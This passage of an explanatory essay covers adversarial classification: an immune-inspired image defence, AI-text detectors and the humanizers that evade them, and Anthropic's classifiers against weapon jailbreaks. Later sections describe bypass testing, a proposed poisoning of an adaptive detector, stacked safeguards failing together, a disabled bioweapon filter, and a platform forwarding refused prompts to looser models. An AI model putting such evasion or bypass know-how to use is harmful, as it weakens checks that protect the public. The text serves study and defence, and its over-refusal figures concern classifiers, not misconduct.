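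Antagonism can, however, have useful effects in a living animal. Doctors treat some blood cancers with CAR T cells, which carry an artificial receptor for a protein on the cancer cells. Solid tumours are harder to treat this way because healthy tissue often has the same protein. *Engineering TCR-controlled fuzzy logic into CAR T cells enhances therapeutic specificity* (2025) describes cells with both an artificial receptor and a natural one. Fragments that bound strongly to the natural receptor increased the cell's response, while those that bound weakly reduced it. In mice with a human tumour, cells designed to use this effect fought the cancer better than ordinary CAR T cells and did little harm to healthy tissue. The designers used antagonism to prevent false alarms, so the experiment doesn't show that tumours exploit it.

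The same effect may be a problem for cancer vaccines, which often contain several tumour fragments. Bourassa and colleagues advise against very large mixtures, because weak fragments could suppress the response to better ones.

They also argue that the immune system as a whole must be fairly robust, since mutated pathogens would otherwise fool it constantly. One reason may be that a T cell responds to little more than how long a fragment binds, which leaves an attacker few directions to exploit. Variety among receptors may also help, because a fragment that binds just too briefly to trigger one T cell may bind for longer to another. Similarly, a cuckoo egg that matches one drongo's eggs may not match a neighbour's.

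### A defence copied from B cells

Other engineers have copied B cells, the white blood cells that make antibodies. When a B cell recognises an invader, it multiplies, and its descendants mutate. Those that bind to the invader best multiply further, so the antibodies improve over several rounds. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Immuno-mimetic Deep Neural Networks (Immuno-Net)*, imitate this process in an image classifier called RAILS, which works in five steps:

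1. Check whether the image looks unusual. The result serves as a warning but does not affect the classification.
2. Find the training images in each class that most resemble the new image, as measured inside a neural network.
3. Make many copies of these images with small random changes.
4. Over several generations, select copies that resemble the new image more closely, combine pairs from the same class pixel by pixel, and add more random changes.
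5. Let the closest 5% of the final copies vote, each for the class of the training images it came from.

Wang and colleagues tested RAILS with PGD, the iterated gradient attack, on three standard collections of images. They compared it with an ordinary network and with DkNN, an earlier defence that finds similar training images but doesn't evolve them:

| Images | Accuracy measured on | Ordinary network | DkNN | RAILS |
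|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Unaltered images | 99.2% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| | Attacked images | 1.0% | 71.1% | 76.7% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Unaltered images | 94.6% | 93.2% | 90.6% |
| | Attacked images | 1.7% | 35.7% | 48.3% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Unaltered images | 87.3% | 86.6% | 82.0% |
| | Attacked images | 32.6% | 41.7% | 52.0% |

Under attack, RAILS did better than DkNN on all three datasets. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, it scored 4.6 percentage points below DkNN and 5.3 below the ordinary network, although Wang and colleagues say it loses no appreciable accuracy on unaltered images.

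The figures for attacked photographs also suggest that the attack was weak. The ordinary network still classified about a third of them correctly, whereas the ordinary network that Pinot and colleagues attacked at the same limit got none right. Even if RAILS still scored 52% under stronger attacks, it would be well below the RobustBench record.

Wang and colleagues do not describe an attack adapted to RAILS. Its random changes and selection of copies make it hard to calculate a gradient through the defence, and gradient masking usually occurs under these conditions. An adaptive attacker could ignore the evolutionary steps and alter the image until the network placed it among training images of the wrong class. Copies of those training images would then start out closest to the altered image, and selection would bring them closer still. In the body, B cells that bind better to an invader are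 more useful against it, but a copy that looks more like an altered image is not necessarily more likely to have the right label.

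## Detectors of AI-written text and tools that disguise it

Most detectors of AI-written text don't change while in use, unlike B cells, which adapt during an infection. Designers train and release a detector, then retrain it weeks or months later. Until then, anyone who wants to pass off AI text as human-written can test the text against the released version.

Companies sell tools called humanizers, which reword AI text to mimic human writing until detectors classify it as human. According to *Humanized but Still True?* (2026), monthly rankings now compare how well 11 to 14 of these tools evade five to seven commercial detectors. Detector companies add reworded text to their training data, and new humanizers then come out to beat the retrained detectors. The researcher Kevin Ren compared this cycle to "rinse-and-repeat" in an MIT News article by Zewe.

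Disguising AI-written text often makes it less accurate. *Humanized but Still True?* found that every commercial tool tested changed details in a large share of documents, mostly by rewording quotations. Even when the test counted only numbers and names, 10 of the 11 tools exceeded its 20% threshold. These changes would probably matter more to a journalist than to a student.

### What a detector measures

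Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes two kinds of detector. GPTZero relies on how predictable a text's word choices are, as measured with a language model, and on how much that predictability varies. Pangram is a neural network trained on examples of human and AI writing. Designers of trained detectors usually collect human text from before 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and have a language model rewrite it. Both versions cover the same content, so the network has to learn differences in style.

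Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* that GPTZero and Pangram often judged text to be human when it came from base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions. The detectors did not make this mistake with the instruction-trained versions. They do not measure authorship directly, and seem to respond largely to habits that instruction training produces.

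A detector's training data goes out of date partly because new language models write differently from earlier ones. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) tested the detector Pangram on scientific abstracts written by GPT 5.4 soon after the model's release in March 2026. Pangram classed only 34% as wholly or partly AI-written, though it did much better after an update in May. In Pangram's own test, it had detected 99.5% of GPT 5.4's text, and Ren and colleagues could not explain the difference.

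Human writing also changes. Ren and colleagues trained a detector on abstracts from 2010 and tested it on later ones, all from before ChatGPT. It wrongly flagged 14% of human sentences from 2010 and 27% of those from 2020. Retraining on recent human text would help, but recent text that is certainly human is now hard to find.

### A game in several rounds

Ren and colleagues simulated the contest over three rounds, using abstracts from 2020 and AI versions of them. They compared an ordinary trained detector with an adaptive one that keeps learning from the texts it meets in service. In outline, a round works like this:

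1. The designer releases a detector.
2. The evader, an AI agent, tries out ways of rewording AI text. It sees the detector's verdicts and stops when the detector usually takes the result for human writing.
3. The ordinary detector judges the newly disguised text without having seen any examples of it.
4. The adaptive detector first retrains on a separate batch of human and newly disguised text, with no labels to show which is which.
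5. Before the next round, the ordinary detector's designer receives labelled examples of the disguise and retrains it.

The ordinary detector always moves first, as in a Stackelberg game, and retraining prepares it only for the previous disguise. The evader tried 10 ways of rewording text before it beat Pangram in the first round, but it needed 15 and then 35 to beat the retrained ordinary detectors.

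### Learning without labels

The adaptive detector starts with text known to be human and an unlabelled mixture of human and AI text. Suppose 25% of the sentences in the mixture are human. If a rule passes every human sentence, the share of the mixture it passes is

0.25 + 0.75 × (share of AI sentences passed)

If 25% of the mixture is human text, a rule that passes all of that text passes at least 25% of the mixture, and exactly 25% only if it flags every AI sentence. The designer can therefore look for the rule that passes the least of the mixture while still passing all the text known to be human. Without the known human text, the search would end with a rule that flagged everything. The designer doesn't need labelled examples of the disguise or the 25% figure. Ren and colleagues prove that this works with unlimited data if some available rule separates the two kinds of text perfectly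 and the human text in the mixture resembles the known human text.

Real data are limited, so the method also estimates how much of the mixture is human. Suppose 20% of the known human sentences score in the most human-looking range, but only 5% of the mixture does. If no AI text scores in that range, the human share is 5/20, or 25%. The method sets aside the most human-looking 25% of the mixture, treats the rest as examples of AI text, retrains the detector and repeats these steps.

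The detector adjusts to recent examples, as some birds do after finding a foreign egg. It doesn't need many examples of a new disguise, provided they resemble each other. Ren and colleagues found that a fairly small number of disguised sentences in the mixture was enough.

### Comparing 27% with 93%

Pangram flagged 96.0% of ordinary AI text but only 27.0% of the disguised text, while the adaptive detector flagged 93.3%. Zewe's article calls the second figure "accuracy", but all three are detection rates, the share of AI text that a detector flags. They don't measure false alarms.

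The two figures also come from different tests. Pangram classified whole abstracts, because its makers do not claim it is reliable on single sentences, while the adaptive detector classified sentences. The evader had designed the disguise to beat Pangram, and the adaptive detector had been trained on examples of the disguise.

A fairer comparison is between the adaptive detector and the researchers' own ordinary detector, which used the same type of network and also judged sentences. In the last round, the ordinary detector found 49% of the disguised sentences and the adaptive one found 99%. Each faced a disguise designed to beat it, although the evader had worked against the adaptive detector's previous version.

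A detector's false alarm rate can be worked out from its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates on human and AI text. Pangram's balanced accuracy was 63.5% on the disguised text, so it must have flagged none of the human abstracts. The adaptive detector's was 94.4% in the last round, so it wrongly flagged about 10% of human sentences, about as many as the ordinary detector did.

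A detector could reduce these false alarms by flagging an abstract only when it flags most of the abstract's sentences. If its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly flag about 0.3% of seven-sentence abstracts. But one person's sentences tend to be alike, so it would probably wrongly flag the same writers repeatedly.

The adaptive detector does well because it trains on examples of the evader's newest disguise. When Ren and colleagues withheld those examples, the evader could beat it too. In practice, an evader could test text against the current version and use whatever worked until the next update, so the advantage depends on how often the detector is updated.

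### Shaping what the detector learns

Users have some control over a detector that learns from their texts. Ren and colleagues mention that attackers might poison the data but do not test such an attack.

One way to do so would be to distort the estimate of how much text is human. In the example above, suppose enough AI text scored in the most human-looking range to raise the share of the mixture in that range from 5% to 10%. The method would then estimate that half the mixture was human, instead of a quarter or less, and would stop treating much of the AI text as AI.

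An attacker could also cause false alarms by submitting many human texts in an unusual style. The method treats text in the mixture as AI-written if it looks unlike the known human text, so the detector might learn to flag everyone who writes in that style. The same could happen without an attacker if a new topic or phrase became popular after the designer collected the known human text.

Ren and colleagues partly address changes in human writing by reversing the method to start with known AI text. In the test on abstracts from 2010 to 2020, this version wrongly flagged about 10% of human sentences in both years, but it was worse at finding AI text. They suggest combining labelled examples of both kinds with the unlabelled mixture. The designer would still have to decide how much weight to give the new text, since giving it little makes the detector harder to poison but slower to recognise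 a new disguise.

### Who gets accused

Suppose 10% of 1,000 essays are AI-written, and a detector flags 90% of them and 2% of the human-written ones. It flags 90 AI essays and 18 human ones, so one in six accusations is false. By the threshold rule, a university should act on a flag alone only if a false accusation is less than five times as bad as missing an AI-written essay. If disguises cut the detection rate to 27%, the detector flags 27 AI essays and the same 18 human ones, and 40% of accusations are false.

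The best commercial detectors probably have false-alarm rates below 2% on the kinds of text that researchers have tested most. Epoch AI gave three of them 495 passages that well-known writers published before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19, 16 of them fiction. All three caught at least 99% of AI text written from a basic prompt, but missed 10% to 18% when the AI imitated a particular author. For scientific writing, they missed 24% to 29% of the imitations.

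The results are less reassuring for recent writing. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested 642 published abstracts from four fields. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any from 2013–2015. These are the shares flagged among those from 2023–2025:

| Field | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Computer science | 9.6% | 6.0% |
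| Political science | 24.1% | 15.2% |
| Theology | 26.6% | 15.2% |

Some of these authors may have used AI, so some of the flags may be correct. The differences could mean that theologians use AI more than chemists do, or that the detectors treat the fields differently. Texts with more long words and academic vocabulary tended to score higher, but this analysis included AI rewrites as well as the originals.

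Karr and colleagues also had a language model improve the prose of each abstract. The detectors flagged 38% to 80% of these polished abstracts, depending on the detector and the period. After a commercial humanizer reworded the AI-written versions, the detectors flagged fewer than 4% of them. Someone who openly uses AI to polish their own work may therefore be more likely to be accused than someone who has AI write everything and then disguises it.

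People who write in a second language may be at particular risk. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Bassett et al. (2026)*, says that detectors flag their work more often. We can't tell from Epoch AI's sample of well-known authors whether this is true of the newest detectors, and Karr and colleagues did not compare native and non-native writers.

Fear of false accusations also changes how people write. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter whose prospective client told her that several detectors had flagged a sample she had written herself. She now avoids certain words and dashes, and sometimes leaves out commas to seem more human. The Reuters Institute reports that some writers add typos on purpose. Like qualified applicants who have to game an admissions rule, these writers have to alter their own work to have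 it classified correctly.

Karr and colleagues recommend that universities never treat a detector's score as sufficient evidence of misconduct, and that they also look at drafts and revision histories. These are harder to fake than a finished essay, though a determined cheat could fake them too.

### Whether detection can last

If AI text became indistinguishable from human text, no detector could work. Ren and colleagues express the limit using the total variation distance, D. For any set of possible texts, compare the chance that a human text falls in it with the chance that an AI text does. D is the largest difference for any set. The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so its detection rate can't exceed its false-alarm rate by more than D, and

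balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + D) / 2

If D were 0.2, no detector could be more than 60% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector that wrongly flagged 2% of human texts could correctly flag at most 22% of AI texts.

Current AI text is far from this limit. Ren and colleagues could tell human sentences from AI sentences almost perfectly whenever they had the right kind of training data. The detectors they tested failed because they were out of date.

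Pangram, which has a commercial interest in the question, argues in *When Will AI Become Undetectable?* that detection need not fail as AI writes better, because a language model's output will always cluster together, like the work of a single author. If so, D could stay large even if every AI text looked human, because most people would write differently from the model. But people whose natural style fell within the cluster would face repeated false alarms. Users can also ask the model for another style, and Pangram's detector missed 10% of the author imitations in Epoch AI's test.

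Another reply is that a detector can classify many texts together. Suppose human and AI scores form bell curves half a standard deviation apart. D is then about 0.2, so the best accuracy on one text is 60%. If 25 texts all come from the same source and their scores vary independently, averaging the scores widens the gap to 2.5 standard deviations and raises accuracy to 89%. This could expose an account that posts only AI-written reviews, but it is less useful to a teacher with three essays from a student who may have written two of them and used AI for the third. The adaptive detector uses many texts only to learn a better rule, so the original limit still applies to each sentence it classifies.

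A watermark changes the AI text itself. Suppose a secret rule marks half of the possible words at each point in a text, and the language model chooses a marked word 60% of the time. In 400 words, a human would use about 200 marked words, with a standard deviation of 10, while the model would use about 240. Someone who knows the rule could detect this difference of four standard deviations, even if readers noticed nothing unusual.

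However, a watermark can identify only text from models whose makers add one, and rewording the text can weaken the watermark. Google's SynthID system for images, audio and video has similar limits. EBU Spotlight, a publication of the European Broadcasting Union, reports that SynthID works only on material made with Google's AI and may fail after heavy editing.

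## Classifiers that guard language models

Companies that run language models also classify text, but by what someone could do with it rather than by who wrote it. A language model that can answer advanced chemistry questions can help a student with homework or help someone make a weapon. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, or bypasses, which are ways of asking that get past this training. Some developers therefore add separate classifiers that check requests and answers and block a narrow class of dangerous content.

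A harmful request that looks harmless is a mimic. In biology, harmful and harmless requests can be very similar, because research on how a virus spreads can help people make either a vaccine or a weapon. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes a request blocked in May 2026 by a classifier at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The request was for help with a grant application for work that would make a virus spread more easily. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work had links to a military research institute.

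### Training on written rules

Anthropic calls its system Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a written list of what the classifiers should allow and what they should block. For example, the rules might allow an explanation of high-school chemistry but not instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. As Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the training has several steps:

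1. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers of every kind on the list, both allowed and forbidden.
2. The researchers vary these examples by paraphrasing them, translating them and imitating known bypasses.
3. A language model invents further bypasses, which the researchers add to the training data.
4. The researchers also add harmless text from contractors, to reduce false alarms.
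5. They train the classifiers to tell allowed content from forbidden content.

Training these classifiers resembles adversarial training for image classifiers, because they learn from disguised examples. But an image attacker can change the pixels only within a set limit, whereas a request can take any wording that still gets a useful answer, so the training examples can cover only some of the possible disguises. Written rules make it easier to respond to a new threat, since the designers can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real ones.

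In the first version, one classifier checked the request and another checked the answer as the guarded model generated it. After every token, which is a word or part of a word, the second classifier estimated the chance that the whole answer would be harmful. If this estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer, but it could not remove what the user had already seen.

### The first tests

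Anthropic first invited 405 people to break a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal bypass, a single method that works on nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports described a method that got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model gave.

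But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude. Few people would want to use such a system, and attackers could easily exploit it with text written to provoke refusals.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons only, with new thresholds and a longer list of harmless content. It blocked more than 95% of automatically generated bypass attempts, compared with 14% for the same language model without classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was not statistically significant, though the effect was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more computation.

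The human testers had therefore attacked a system too strict to use, while the usable system had faced only automated attacks. A public test in February 2025 partly filled this gap. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four people had succeeded by the end of the seventh. One of them used a universal bypass, and another used a bypass that Anthropic considered borderline.

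Anthropic points out that the conditions favoured the attackers. An automated grader told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could update them in normal use.

A 95% block rate also gives less protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If each new bypass had an independent 4.4% chance of working on a question, an attacker who tried 16 would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker could build on that success, though it would not be a universal bypass.

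### Reading an answer together with its request

The first version was weak partly because the classifier that judged the answer did not see the request. "Two spoonfuls, twice a day" is harmless if the question was about cough syrup and dangerous if it was about a poison, and a classifier that reads only the answer can't tell which. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the request first and keeps it in context while reading the answer as it appears.

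Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% of a set of hard science questions right, but only 32% under one kind of disguise and 49% under another. Spammers face the same trade-off when they hide a link so well that recipients can't find it. The gap between 32% and 49% concerned Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

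### A cheap first stage

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the two classifiers it replaced. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade, in which a small classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The small classifier used about a third as much computation as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore needed about 43% (1/3 + 0.1) of the computation required to run the large classifier on everything.

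Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because the system refuses an exchange only if the second stage also flags it. But the second stage checks only the exchanges that the first stage flags, so the designers set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks that testers had already tried.

In the final version, a linear probe replaces the small classifier. A language model calculates thousands of internal numbers for each token it reads or writes. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, as the simplest image classifiers do. The system averages this score over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't set it off. The probe needs little extra computation because the guarded model has already calculated the numbers it uses. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe adds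 about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

This system ran as a shadow deployment on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025. In a shadow deployment, a system usually scores traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage as suspicious. The second stage combined the probe's score with that of a larger classifier, weighted nearly equally, and flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. It therefore cleared about 99% of the exchanges it received.

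The table compares the four systems. A bypass is high-risk if it got more than five of eight questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

| System | Computation (first version = 100) | High-risk bypasses found | Attempts by testers | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
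| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system thus uses 3.5% as much computation as the first version's classifiers, rather than adding 3.5% to the guarded model's computation. If the first version added 23.7%, the final one adds about 0.8%, which is consistent with the roughly 1% that Anthropic gives in its summary.

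Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but those figures come from different samples and versions of the classifiers. In the table, the refusal rate falls by only about a third from the first system to the last, and both intermediate systems had lower rates than the last.

Most of the remaining refusals are probably false alarms. Suppose one exchange in a million is a real attempt to get help with a weapon. The system refuses 500 exchanges in a million, so at most one refusal in 500 is correct. By the threshold rule, these refusals are still worthwhile if missing a real attempt does at least 500 times as much harm as refusing a harmless request. Missing a real attempt almost certainly does that much harm when the weapon could kill thousands of people.

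### What testers can rule out

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal bypass, meaning one that got all eight questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. This suggests that universal bypasses are hard to find. But if similar testers found one every 580 hours on average, they would still have a 5% chance of finding none in 1,736 hours, and four people working full time could put in 580 hours in less than a month.

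The differences between the systems are also uncertain, because testers found so few high-risk bypasses. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk bypasses on average, with about a 12% chance of at most one. At the rate for the cascade without a probe, that chance is close to 50%. These calculations treat attempts as independent, but testers learn from earlier attempts. The testers of the last two systems also had some different questions and a new reward scheme.

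Test results also depend on who does the testing. The paid testers found no universal bypass for the cascade without a probe, but experts outside that programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools. Adaptive attackers have defeated many published defences, both for language models and for images. Classifiers that guard language models also lack a certificate like the one randomised smoothing provides, because nothing limits how far an attacker can reword a request.

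Anthropic designed the classifiers, ran the tests and chose the standard for success. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also tested versions of the system, but the published rates come from Anthropic's own programme. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the test of the prototype required a universal bypass, because a bypass that worked on only some of the questions would have shown a concerning gap.

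Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal bypasses because making a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert needs reliable help with nearly all of them. Their most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues treat this kind of calculation as an illustration, because it assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. In their test, more than 30 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest. An attacker with some training may need help with only one or two steps, so Willison's objection is strongest for attackers who already know a lot.

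### Why layers can fail together

Sharma and colleagues compare their classifiers and the guarded model's own training to slices of Swiss cheese. A stack of slices has no hole right through it if the holes are in different places. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* by Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) examines whether this is true of real safeguards. If two detectors have miss rates p₁ and p₂, the share of harmful inputs that gets past both is

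p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Suppose each detector misses 10% of harmful inputs:

| Correlation between misses | Harmful inputs that get past both | Share of the first detector's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A second detector is therefore much less useful if it tends to miss the same inputs as the first. This may be why the probe and the larger classifier work well together. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier tests, the scores of these two agreed less than those of two ordinary classifiers. The probe and the larger classifier also missed fewer attacks than the two ordinary classifiers and used less computation.

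Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open language model, and tested them with an automated attacker that adapted to each defence. The strongest safeguard, a separate classifier, let through 3% of attacks alone. All seven together let through 2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then removed that classifier and tested the other six as a group. An attacker facing all six at once got 57% of harmful requests through, compared with 65% against the best of the six alone. A designer might have predicted 47% for the group, because that share had got past every one of the six in separate tests. The researchers also tested four pairs of safeguards, and none did better than its stronger member alone.

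The experiment can't show whether the overlap arises because the six weaker safeguards share blind spots or because some requests are easier to get answered. The correlations between these safeguards' misses ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, but two runs of the same attack with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62, because the language model answers some harmful requests much more readily than others.

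Adding layers also increased false alarms. The unguarded language model refused 8% of harmless prompts. The strictest single safeguard raised this to 39%, and all seven together raised it to 83%. Of the 100 harmless prompts, the full stack refused 23 that were answered with each safeguard on its own, partly because some safeguards change what the others receive.

The strongest safeguard's 3% miss rate also depended on the attacker. A second automated attacker, which made about a thirtieth as many attempts, got 19% of its attacks past the same classifier. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested only two small open models and single-message attacks, so their figures may not apply to commercial systems. But the results are a good reason to test a whole stack against several kinds of attacker instead of estimating its strength from tests of each part.

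### Outside the classifiers' reach

Low refusal rates are easier to achieve when the forbidden class is narrow. According to *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (Constantin, 2026), when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its classifiers blocked almost all questions about biology, and the false alarms became a running joke. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the rules separating allowed from restricted biology, which cut blocks by about 85%. Blocked questions go to an older, less capable model that can still answer them. This makes each false alarm less harmful, so the threshold rule allows more of them than it would if the system refused to answer.

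A classifier also can't stop a request that never reaches it. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the record-keeping. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the outside companies that vetted them did so inadequately.

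Anthropic later used a language model to search the transcripts, and it marked 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate testing, and 62 came from neither. The language model was itself acting as a classifier and may have missed some harmful exchanges.

A smaller fault had appeared earlier, in the test of the prototype. The classifier flagged the model's answers to one tester, but a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after each flag, which made it seem that the tester had found a universal bypass.

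Senders can also take a refused request elsewhere. In the grant application case, the request came through an intermediary platform. Whenever Claude rejected a prompt, the platform automatically passed it to other companies' models with looser safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts, but Business Standard reports that the operator later regained access under new identities.
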